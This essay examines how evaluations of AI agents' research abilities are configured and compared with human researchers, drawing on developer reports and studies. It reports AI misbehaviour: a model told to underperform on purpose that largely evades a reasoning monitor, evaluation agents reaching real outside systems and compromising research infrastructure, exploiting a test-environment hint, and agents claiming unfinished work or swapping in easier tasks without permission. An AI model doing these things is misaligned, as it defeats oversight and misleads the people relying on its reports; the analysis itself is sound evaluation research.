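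Anthropic described an expert solution with a 4× speedup for Opus 4.6. If that is the reference code here, and the new speedups are measured relative to it, Opus 5's final code was about 57 times as fast as the original code. That is slower than the code it wrote when it started from the original. Mythos 5's final code would be about 33 times as fast as the original. But Anthropic also switched to a more neutral prompt for the harder version, so the better starting code may not explain the slower result.

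Evaluators can partly fix the argument by testing several settings and using the best result. Anthropic does this in a biology test for Opus 5, where the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will form a working shell. It gets one H100, 24 hours, two million tokens and no internet access. In one condition it can only reason about the sequences, in another it also gets a pretrained protein model, and in three more it gets public data to train its own model. Some of this data was potentially misleading. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both detected this, but Opus 5 corrected for it more consistently and scored higher. A model that didn't detect it could do worse with the data than without it, and an evaluator who tested only with the data would then underestimate the model.

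Repeated attempts help for the same reason. Anthropic ran each of its research evaluations 30 times for Opus 4.6 and mostly reported the highest score. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, 30 independent attempts will include at least one success about 96% of the time. The best of 30 attempts overstates how reliable the model is, but that error is cautious when the aim is to rule out an ability.

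### Help the evaluators didn't provide

Evaluators can greatly underestimate a model if they test it with only a standard scaffold, as Opus 4.6's results on the kernel task show. With the standard scaffold, its best speedup was 190×, just short of the level Anthropic considers equal to eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427×, well past the 40-hour level. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, rather than the model, were limiting performance.

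Some additions make less difference. ExploitBench is a cybersecurity test with 16 levels of progress toward an attack on a web browser's code. Opus 5's average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 when Anthropic added an automatic prompt to keep trying whenever the model stopped early.

Time limits can also hide an ability. OpenAI's experts had Astra look for unknown security flaws in a widely used browser, with web access and up to 64 subagents. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so it would have failed a 24-hour test. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. The easier target was useful because it showed that Astra might have the ability, which the test on the official release then confirmed.

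OpenAI therefore calls its evaluation results a lower bound, because longer runs, further training or a different scaffold could bring out more capability. This caution is sensible, but showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. A developer can use the same results for this only by leaving a margin between the score and the threshold, and nobody knows how large the margin should be.

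The problem is especially serious for AI research, because the most important user is the developer. OpenAI tests Astra's ability to train language models on a single H100, but a frontier laboratory can give an agent far more compute. OpenAI says that success on this small task doesn't show that the model could plan and carry out a frontier-scale training run. Failure would be just as hard to extrapolate from, since an agent that fails with one GPU might do better with a thousand.

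The argument also assumes that the model is trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows what Astra can do when asked, and isn't evidence that it underperforms unprompted. But OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did, and giving the model more compute or internet access wouldn't fix that.

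### The case for realistic settings

A test with generous settings may predict little about how useful an agent would be at work. On Anthropic's short biology tests, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out a complete project, designing 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two tries and nothing in the other, because it got stuck verifying its own work.

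Three runs are very few, but Anthropic used them as part of its case that Opus 5 is the less capable model in biology. The company's short tests, designed to bring out the models' best performance, didn't show this weakness. A habit of endless checking could presumably also ruin a long machine learning project.

Realistic settings should also produce fewer false alarms. Opus 4.6 passed the 40-hour mark on the kernel task, yet both Anthropic and METR judged that it could not fully automate AI research. Generous settings may also include unintended help. In an OpenAI biology test, the model had to pick proteins that bind to a target and was not supposed to know how many answers were correct. Some early versions worked out that there was only one because an identifier in the test environment contained "single_true".

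Generous settings also take more compute. PostTrainBench Lite, the version OpenAI uses, halves the time limit to five hours and keeps 12 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, so one pass takes 60 GPU-hours instead of 280. The savings matter mainly because developers repeat these tests for many versions of a model, often just before a release.

People usually answer the worry about false alarms by saying that a missed danger is worse. This argument is convincing for Opus 4.6. Anthropic decided that the model was in a "gray zone" and wrote the report on misalignment risks that its threshold would have required, although it believed the model was below the threshold. If this was a false alarm, it made some extra work for the company. The argument is weaker for thresholds that trigger more drastic measures, such as halting internal work, because a developer that has stopped work over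 several false alarms may start to doubt its tests.

Developers' decisions have to hold for months, but workplaces change, so a test that exactly matches today's conditions may be out of date soon after a model's release. In early 2026, a realistic test of Opus 4.6 on the kernel task would have used Anthropic's standard scaffold and measured 190×. Opus 4.7 later reached 372× with the standard scaffold, which is closer to what Opus 4.6 had already achieved with the experimental one.

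Generous settings seem right for the initial screening, with the best result from several conditions used as an estimate of the model's upper limit. If a model fails by a wide margin, the developer can stop testing. If it passes, a realistic trial can show whether it can still do the task under ordinary working conditions. In 2026, the strongest models pass nearly all of the screening tests, so the assessment has to rely mostly on evidence from realistic trials.

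### What developers disclose about their tests

OpenAI used five tests of AI research skills for Astra. The table gives the settings it describes.

| Test | Hardware | Time limit | Internet | Score during the run | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Real OpenAI experiments with bugs |
| KernelGen 1P | OpenAI's own hardware | Not stated | Not stated | Tests of speed and correctness | Development environment and reference materials |
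| NanoGPT | One H100 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Training code |
| PostTrainBench Lite | One H100 | 5 hours | Yes | Agent's own evaluations | Base model and stored datasets |
| MLE-Bench Revised | GPUs, type not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Up to three test scores | Data and instructions |

OpenAI doesn't mention hints for any of these tests, though the reference materials in KernelGen could contain some. It says it tried various scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but doesn't specify which ones it used in these tests.

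The debugging test is the closest to everyday research. It has 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. It's hard to judge how reliable that conclusion is without knowing how long Astra had or what it could run.

MLE-Bench Revised lets the agent see its test score up to three times, which would disqualify an entry on the public MLE-bench leaderboard. This is defensible in a safety assessment, because the aim is to find the most the model can do. OpenAI also generates a set of strong solutions using extra compute, then grades the model's ordinary solutions by where they rank within that set. A high score therefore means the extra compute adds little. OpenAI says MLE-Bench Revised is closer to its ceiling than the original MLE-bench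 was.

Scoring rules can conceal ability as well. PostTrainBench Lite gives full marks to an agent that matches the model developer's own instruction-tuned version, and nothing extra for beating it. Agents have already beaten the official version on function calling, so the cap hides exactly the kind of result a safety assessment should look for. The NanoGPT test avoids this problem by scoring the share of training time the agent removes:

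$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The best human solution scores 72.38% and trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A perfect score would require training a model in zero time, so an agent could beat the human record by a lot and still have room to improve.

Anthropic discloses less about its AI research tasks than about its biology tests. It reports that it gave Opus 4.6 various tools, tried different prompt lengths, wrote new prompts after studying failures, and used methods such as external memory. But when it describes the individual tasks, it doesn't give time limits or say whether the agent had internet access. It publishes exact limits on time, tokens and hardware for the biology tests, so it evidently could do the same for AI research.

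### Staff surveys and observed acceleration

When Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tasks, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that the final count of staff who thought the model could meet the threshold was zero out of 16.

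METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found this evidence inadequate. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%. The survey's title and wording may have nudged people toward low answers, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. METR also doubted that employees who hadn't used the model for long could judge the most that anyone might get out of it.

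METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research. It recommended a larger sample, more neutral questions and an answer option for a chance below 1%. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, one of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says the company removed nothing.

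For Opus 5, Anthropic relied on its staff's daily use of the model before release and on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work. Staff found that Opus 5 was not close to replacing them, and especially not the more senior ones. The measures showed a real speedup, mostly in engineering rather than research judgment, but not a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace. Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

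This evidence has an advantage over any benchmark because the agents work on real projects with the company's own code and tools. In that sense, the settings are both generous and realistic. But employees with deadlines use a model to get their work done, which may be far from the best way to find its limits. Measures of acceleration also lag, since they can detect a dramatic speedup only once it has begun. METR suggested tracking earlier signs, such as spending on the inputs to AI research and improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

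METR also objected that AI could dramatically speed up progress without completely replacing anyone, for instance if agents ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction. The second condition of Anthropic's threshold for Opus 5 covers this case. This condition makes the internal measures more important, but outsiders can't check the unpublished ones.

### The risk of connecting a test to the internet

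Generous settings usually include internet access, which can let agents reach systems outside the test as well as copy answers. In 2026, agents in cybersecurity evaluations reached real outside systems, including some at Hugging Face. These incidents made Anthropic less certain how its models behave, so in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low.

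After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put strict controls on its training and evaluations. It strengthened them when it realized Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused any work that didn't comply. It also switched to an offline version of ExploitGym, which tests agents on writing attacks on software. In this version, the agent can't install packages during a run. OpenAI says these restrictions make cheating harder and give the agent fewer ways to escape the test environment.

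The incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where agents are supposed to break into systems, so a typical machine learning task is probably less risky. But research agents use the same models and have other reasons to go online. For example, PostTrainBench Lite still gives Astra internet access.

Running a test without internet access makes it safer but weakens any conclusion that a model lacks an ability, since the agent may fail only because it can't download a package or dataset. Local copies of the packages, documentation and datasets that researchers commonly use would restore much of what the agent loses. PostTrainBench Lite already includes a store of Hugging Face datasets, so OpenAI could probably run it offline without changing the task much.

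A local copy can't include things the evaluators didn't think of, and access to those is a large part of the reason for allowing internet use. To check whether this matters, an evaluator could repeat a few tasks with a live connection while people watch. OpenAI did something similar in its browser test, where Astra had web access and experts supervised it for safety without giving it ideas. Expert supervision for 41 hours is expensive, so developers are unlikely to do this for every task. But if agents with live access do no better than offline ones on those few tasks, the developer has some reason to trust the offline results on the rest.

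## Which settings match the work of an AI laboratory?

AI companies publish little about how their researchers work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of the fuller accounts, covers how the company's research staff use coding agents and describes research as a chain of steps. Researchers design a change to a model, write evaluations to measure its effect, and write the software to test it at scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and add the changes that work to one of the company's main models. A failure at any step can hold up the whole chain, but a benchmark usually tests only one or two steps.

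### Working conditions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI says compute limits its progress and may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. Its projects also seem to share a pool of GPUs. In the week after OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments on August 7, 2026, the number of GPUs used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed GPUs went to other models. In most benchmarks, by contrast, the agent has its hardware to itself for the whole run, so a wasted experiment takes no compute from other projects.

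We found no first-hand figures for how long researchers wait for GPUs, how many GPU-hours each researcher gets, or how large the companies' internal codebases are. The only per-researcher figure we found is for use of the language models that run the agents. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 worth of these models a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, so people who mainly run experiments may use more or less.

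The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a budget of $500 a day for model calls. That is large for a public test but less than the median OpenAI researcher spends. The comparison is rough because an OpenAI researcher's spending may cover several projects. In total, OpenAI's research organization gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

Researchers can also ask colleagues for help. OpenAI has internal channels for technical support, and several teams have held office hours to help others fix their experiments. Fewer people now use them, and one team has stopped its sessions. The company links this to agents, which staff find very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure.

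Agents at a company may also work under closer supervision than benchmark agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. If blocks were spread evenly, about 8% of runs with 4,000 decisions would include at least one. Blocks probably cluster in a few kinds of task, so most machine learning experiments may never trigger one.

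### Where benchmarks are easier and where they are harder

The table compares these conditions with a typical benchmark. Some of the laboratory entries are inferences from the companies' accounts, which don't cover every point.

| Condition | AI laboratory | Typical benchmark | More generous to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Very large in total, but shared | One GPU or one machine | Laboratory |
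| Access to compute | Priorities can change within days | Reserved for the whole run | Benchmark |
| Software | Internal infrastructure that often needs troubleshooting | Clean container with packages installed | Benchmark |
| Help | Colleagues, support channels and the literature | Sometimes the web, no people | Laboratory |
| Feedback | Can take a long time and be hard to interpret | Often a score within minutes or hours | Benchmark |
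| Problem | The researcher may have to define it | Written down, with a metric | Benchmark |
| Best answer | Unknown, and may not exist | A strong solution usually exists | Benchmark |
| Oversight | May block an action during the work | Usually a check of the logs afterward | Benchmark |

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several of these differences. Their Kaggle competitions have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and a fixed metric. They point out that real AI research may not start with a clear problem, and that finding the right data and metric is part of the work. They also screened 586 competitions by hand and left out any whose grading they couldn't reproduce. A benchmark with automatic scoring has to do this, but it favors tidy problems.

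MLE-bench still tests skills that a laboratory needs, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training jobs and finding out why a model performs badly. Chan and colleagues recommend further evaluations based on the daily work of people who train large language models.

A known answer helps an agent even if the agent never sees it. It guarantees that the problem has a solution, so more effort is likely to succeed, and it lets the evaluator write a reliable test. On CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Agents have done much worse in two studies where no published answer existed.

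### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. The agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the problem, then review what the agent writes.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their authors wrote the questions and helped set the budgets. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with internet access, a full virtual machine and the ability to start subagents. They could also get reviews of their drafts from a subagent and three outside AI tools.

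The authors graded the papers on the conference's scales.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering for their experiments without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

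The research itself was much weaker. The tables agent tried six ways of using the model's internals to detect when new data would make the model's predictions less accurate. It gave up on all six within 14 hours, after small experiments, and then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a simpler detector that used only the model's predictions. This detector scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

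These experiments show why ambiguous feedback is hard to use. When a small experiment finds nothing, either the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and the agent gets no score that would show which. Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents usually assumed the idea was wrong and moved on to a less ambitious one.

The AI reviews had a similar problem. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the agents' own reviewer had recognized the flaws or would have rejected any paper.

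The agents did find a few things that interested the experts. Training a language model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations. The personas agent found, for example, that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Even blind conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This unreliability matters less here because neither paper was close to acceptance and the reviewers' criticisms were specific. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably.

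Newer or stronger models might do better. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. A repeat of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although that agent did find and use real data.

The tests also differ from laboratory work. The agents had six days, while the original authors had months and used far more GPU time. The agents had to submit a paper even if it made more sense to drop the project. But they were also given information that a researcher starting a new project might have to work out alone. The background for the tables question explained why most existing detectors didn't fit and listed four features of the models that a good detector could use.

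An AI company may not need its agents to write papers that would pass conference review. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures. If it depends mostly on improving those measures, agents could speed up a laboratory's work a lot even if their papers would be rejected.

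### Fifteen follow-up papers

About half of the 15 research directions that scientists proposed for *Into the Unknown* have no single number to improve. For instance, one is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its result becomes useless. The agent has to decide which experiments would show this.

Lee and colleagues turned each scientist's requirements into a list of questions for an automated judge, GPT-6 Astra. The questions test three conditions:

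- Integrity: the paper doesn't invent results, and its claims match the code and logs.
- Completeness: the submission contains all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

The judge grades each submission four times, and an item passes if at least three of the four gradings pass it. A submission is valid only if it passes every item under all three conditions.

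None of the 135 submissions was valid. In the table, "research items" are the items for completeness and sufficiency. The last two columns count submissions out of 15.

| Model | Integrity items passed | Research items passed | Passed every integrity item | Met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
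| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how strict the rule is. If a rubric has 40 items and an agent passes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 40 only about 13% of the time ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$). Some items also concern records rather than science. Required files, such as a dated plan written before the final tests or separate logs for each training run, were missing or inadequate in 128 submissions.

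But missing paperwork can't explain all the failures. Lee and colleagues found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets and 104 had inadequate analysis. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent hadn't completed. A laboratory that received such a paper would have to check everything before using any of it, which could take much of the time the agent had saved.

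As in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents tended not to start over. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on part of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. The agent tried many times to improve the method, then acknowledged that it had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues saw similar behavior in 34 of the 64 runs they read. In 21, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

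The two studies' findings on the honesty of Claude Opus 4.8 seem to conflict. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in its runs, and it tended to drop attractive claims that its experiments didn't support. In *Into the Unknown*, all 15 of its submissions failed the integrity check, and nine claimed unfinished work as complete. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught all five cases where one had invented or misreported a result. The standards also differ. In *Into the Unknown*, a submission fails the integrity check if its paper doesn't match its code, which can happen by accident.

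The results also call for caution because GPT-6 Astra both graded the submissions and came first. A model may score work that resembles its own too highly, so Astra's lead is less certain than its failure to produce a valid paper. Most of the tasks come from physics and chemistry, so the results are only indirect evidence about research on language models.

### What the companies report from real use

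In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

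This doesn't mean that agents succeed without help nearly half the time. If $s$ is the share of all tasks that succeed and $i$ is the share of those successes with an intervention, the share that succeed without one is

$$u = s(1-i)$$

Because $i$ is more than one half, $u$ is less than half of $s$. For example, if agents succeeded on 80% of such tasks, they did so without an intervention on fewer than 40%. They might have completed more on their own, because some interventions may have been unnecessary.

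The tasks weren't a random sample, because researchers choose what to delegate and presumably avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed many of the open-ended ones. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown noticeably since.

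Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, so at least 64% was at the lower level. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

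Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages. METR criticized the company's earlier staff survey partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions, as METR's previous research had shown. Work records avoid some of that problem, but Anthropic still decides how to divide the work into tasks and how to rate them. A quarter of the tasks could also account for much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

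The companies' reports are compatible with the rejection of the two papers. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were good at engineering, which is much of a laboratory's work. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a person also chooses the task and can correct the agent when it goes wrong. The agents that wrote the papers had nobody to tell them that their experiments were too small.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. This is right about speed, because speed depends on everything else a company does. But AI's effect is hard to isolate even inside a company. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, as their use of agents grew, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

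### Which settings a public benchmark can copy

Several laboratory conditions are easy to reproduce. An evaluator can allow internet access, supply a large, untidy repository, and pay for as many model calls as an OpenAI researcher uses. The evaluator could imitate a shared cluster by having several agents queue jobs on the same GPUs, and could also delay results or give no score, so that the agent has to judge its own experiments.

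Open questions are harder to include in a benchmark because somebody has to grade the answers. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because an expert needed days for each review. The automated judge in *Into the Unknown* took 63 hours to grade all 135 submissions, or about 28 minutes each, but it could only check conditions that scientists had written down in advance. A benchmark can have many tasks or in-depth judgment by experts, but having both would take a great deal of expert time.

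Human help is also difficult to standardize. A benchmark that allows no help is harder than working in a laboratory, but different helpers will give different advice. As a compromise, evaluators could let the agent question someone who follows fixed rules, save the agent's work before each answer, and grade the saved versions as well as the final one.

A public benchmark can't include a company's private code, its unpublished results or a training run on thousands of GPUs. Outside evaluators would have to work inside the company to test agents with these. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations do this, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have. The evaluators could run the same agent on a public task and a similar internal one to see how well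 the public score predicts performance at the company.

Working conditions in an AI laboratory vary between researchers and change quickly, so even evaluators with full access wouldn't find a single realistic setting to copy. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile for agent time uses more than ten times as much of it, measured in dollars, as the median researcher. On July 20, the company shut down the container service it used for training, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with many more restrictions, and teams had to reorganize their work, so a test that matched the company's setup in early July would have been out of date by August.

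Matching the settings to a particular job makes more sense. To predict how well an agent will repair failed training runs, an evaluator should supply a large codebase, real error logs and someone to answer questions. To predict whether it can choose a research direction, the evaluator should pose an open question, provide no running score and have an expert judge the result. The two rejected papers show that success at repairs is a poor predictor of success at choosing a direction.

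## What makes a comparison between agents and human researchers fair?

A claim that an agent beats human researchers depends on what each side had to work with. To make the comparison fair, an evaluator can try to equalize information, tools, hardware, elapsed time, hours of work, money and the number of attempts.

Hardware and the number of attempts are the easiest to match between agents and human researchers, since the evaluator can assign identical machines and count submissions. Information is harder to match, even when both get the same documents. The model was trained on far more papers than any person has read, and its training data may include the answer. The person may also know from experience which published methods fail in practice.

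Many researchers now use AI for part of their work, so the evaluator has to decide whether to test people with or without it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked 28 safety researchers for ways to train unwanted behavior, such as deception, out of small language models. The researchers could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. This rule keeps AI-generated ideas out of the human results, but it may not match how the researchers normally work.

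Elapsed time and hours of work differ because people don't work around the clock. Someone who spends a week on a problem might work 40 of its 168 hours, while an agent can work all of them. An evaluator could equalize both by pausing the agent every evening, but the costs would still differ unless the hourly rates were the same. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, and each agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, so eight hours of work cost $1,200 for a person and about $32 for an agent. With a $1,200 budget, the agent could work for about 300 hours.

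### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical example in which a person and an agent each try to improve a model, and every experiment takes one GPU-hour. The person works eight hours a day and has one GPU, which keeps running overnight. The agent has eight GPUs and runs continuously. The person is paid $150 an hour, the agent's model calls cost $10 an hour, and each GPU costs $3 an hour. After 24 hours, the person scores 60. The agent scores 50 after three hours and gains five points each time its running time doubles.

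| What is equal | Agent's score | Person's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: 24 hours | 65, with 192 GPU-hours | 60, with 24 GPU-hours | Agent |
| GPU-hours: 24 | 50, after 3 hours | 60, after 24 hours | Person |
| Hours of work: 8 | 57, with 64 GPU-hours | 60, with 24 GPU-hours | Person |
| Money: $1,272 | 68, after 37 hours | 60, after 24 hours | Agent |

The agent wins when both have the same amount of time, because it runs eight times as many experiments, but the person chooses better experiments and wins when both run the same number. Both results are correct, so someone could truthfully report either one alone.

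The last row also depends on the wage. If the person cost $30 an hour, the day's budget would be $312, which would pay for about nine hours of the agent's time. The agent would then score 58 and lose.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EverMine*, faced a similar problem in comparing agents with each other. Their agents search for signals that predict cryptocurrency returns. Each full run has separate limits on seven resources, including $10 of model calls, 1,000 submissions, 16 hours of CPU time and 48 hours of active running time, and it ends when the agent reaches any one of them. Li and colleagues say that these forms of effort aren't interchangeable. They measure how far a run has progressed by the resource closest to its limit:

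$$B(t) = \max_j \frac{C_j(t)}{L_j}$$

Here $C_j(t)$ is how much of resource $j$ the agent has used by time $t$, and $L_j$ is the limit. An agent that has spent $5 of its $10 but made 900 of its 1,000 submissions is at 90%. The measure leaves out running time, which depends partly on how long the agent waits for other systems. Li and colleagues state that the measure sets no exchange rates between resources. Two runs at 90% may have used very different amounts of each.

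They could avoid exchange rates because the agents they compared had identical limits. A comparison with people can't avoid them so easily, because it has to weigh a person's salary against an agent's tokens. Even pricing one model took some judgment. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on their own machines and estimated its cost at 0.6 times the official price. At the official price, the same $10 would have bought 40% fewer tokens.

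Evaluators can let readers make their own comparison by plotting results against several resources separately, as Li and colleagues do for their agents. A study with human participants could do the same by logging their hours, GPU use and experiments, and saving their work at regular intervals.

### Kaggle contestants as a human baseline

The Kaggle leaderboards used in MLE-bench provide a ready-made human baseline of hundreds or thousands of participants, but those people competed under very different conditions, sometimes years earlier. The table draws on the description by Chan and colleagues.

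| Condition | Contestants | Agents | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Often weeks or months | 24 hours | Contestants |
| Hours of work | Unknown | Up to 24 | Unknown |
| Official scores during the work | Often up to five a day | None, only a format check | Contestants |
| Hardware | A free 16GB P100 GPU, or their own machines | One 24GB A10 GPU and 36 virtual CPUs | Unknown |
| Methods | Those available at the time | Those available today | Agents |
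| Training data | All the public data | Often less, because some becomes test data | Contestants |
| Test data | Kaggle's private test set | Usually a new test set | Unknown |
| Choice of competition | Contestants choose | All 75 | Contestants |
| Prize money | $25,974 per competition on average | None | Contestants |

Nobody knows how large the difference in time is in hours of work, though it looks enormous. A contestant who spends three hours on the competition every weekend for two months works about as long as the agent does, while another might work on it full-time.

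Newer methods may be the agents' biggest advantage. An agent entering an old image competition can use a network that didn't exist when the contestants competed. Chan and colleagues rated each competition's difficulty for an engineer today, but the medal thresholds still come from the original leaderboard. Estimating this advantage would require recruiting engineers to redo some old competitions with current methods, which would lose most of the savings from using Kaggle's results.

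The new test sets are a smaller concern. Chan and colleagues checked that Kaggle's sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new data, and that gold-medal submissions got results consistent with the leaderboard. They expect the scores to be comparable, especially on average. But the new test set for a single competition could be slightly easier or harder, which could determine whether an agent earns a medal.

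Some agents are at a further disadvantage because they train on less of the data. AIRA2, for instance, never trains on the 20% of labeled examples it reserves for hidden scoring, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe their comparison with other agents, which could train on all the examples, as conservative. The comparison with human contestants is conservative for the same reason, but AIRA2 had eight H200 GPUs, and probably few contestants had that much computing power.

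People on the leaderboard also put in very different amounts of effort. OpenAI's o1-preview beat the median contestant in 29.4% of its attempts, but that contestant may have entered the competition to learn and made only a few submissions, so beating them is weak evidence that an agent can match a professional. Winning a medal is much harder. According to Chan and colleagues, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, and those people could choose which ones to enter.

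o1-preview also won an average of seven gold medals per pass through the benchmark, while a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest rank. Chan and colleagues caution that some of these competitions didn't award medals, that they had changed the data and grading, and that the agent often had newer technology.

The choice of competitions also affects the comparison. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, reported that its agent beat more than half of the human competitors on competitions the company had selected. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available then would have beaten the median on MLE-bench only about 10% of the time, and concluded that MLE-bench's competitions were harder.

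Agents and people each have advantages, several of unknown size, so there is no good way to adjust the medal rate to compare them fairly. The medal rate is more useful for comparing agents with each other, since they all have to meet the same thresholds.

### Experts working on the same problem

The most direct approach is to recruit experts and give them the same problem, machine and scoring program as the agents. This removes differences in the test data and in the methods available when the work was done. But it is expensive, because a hard research task can take an expert several days and each task needs several experts.

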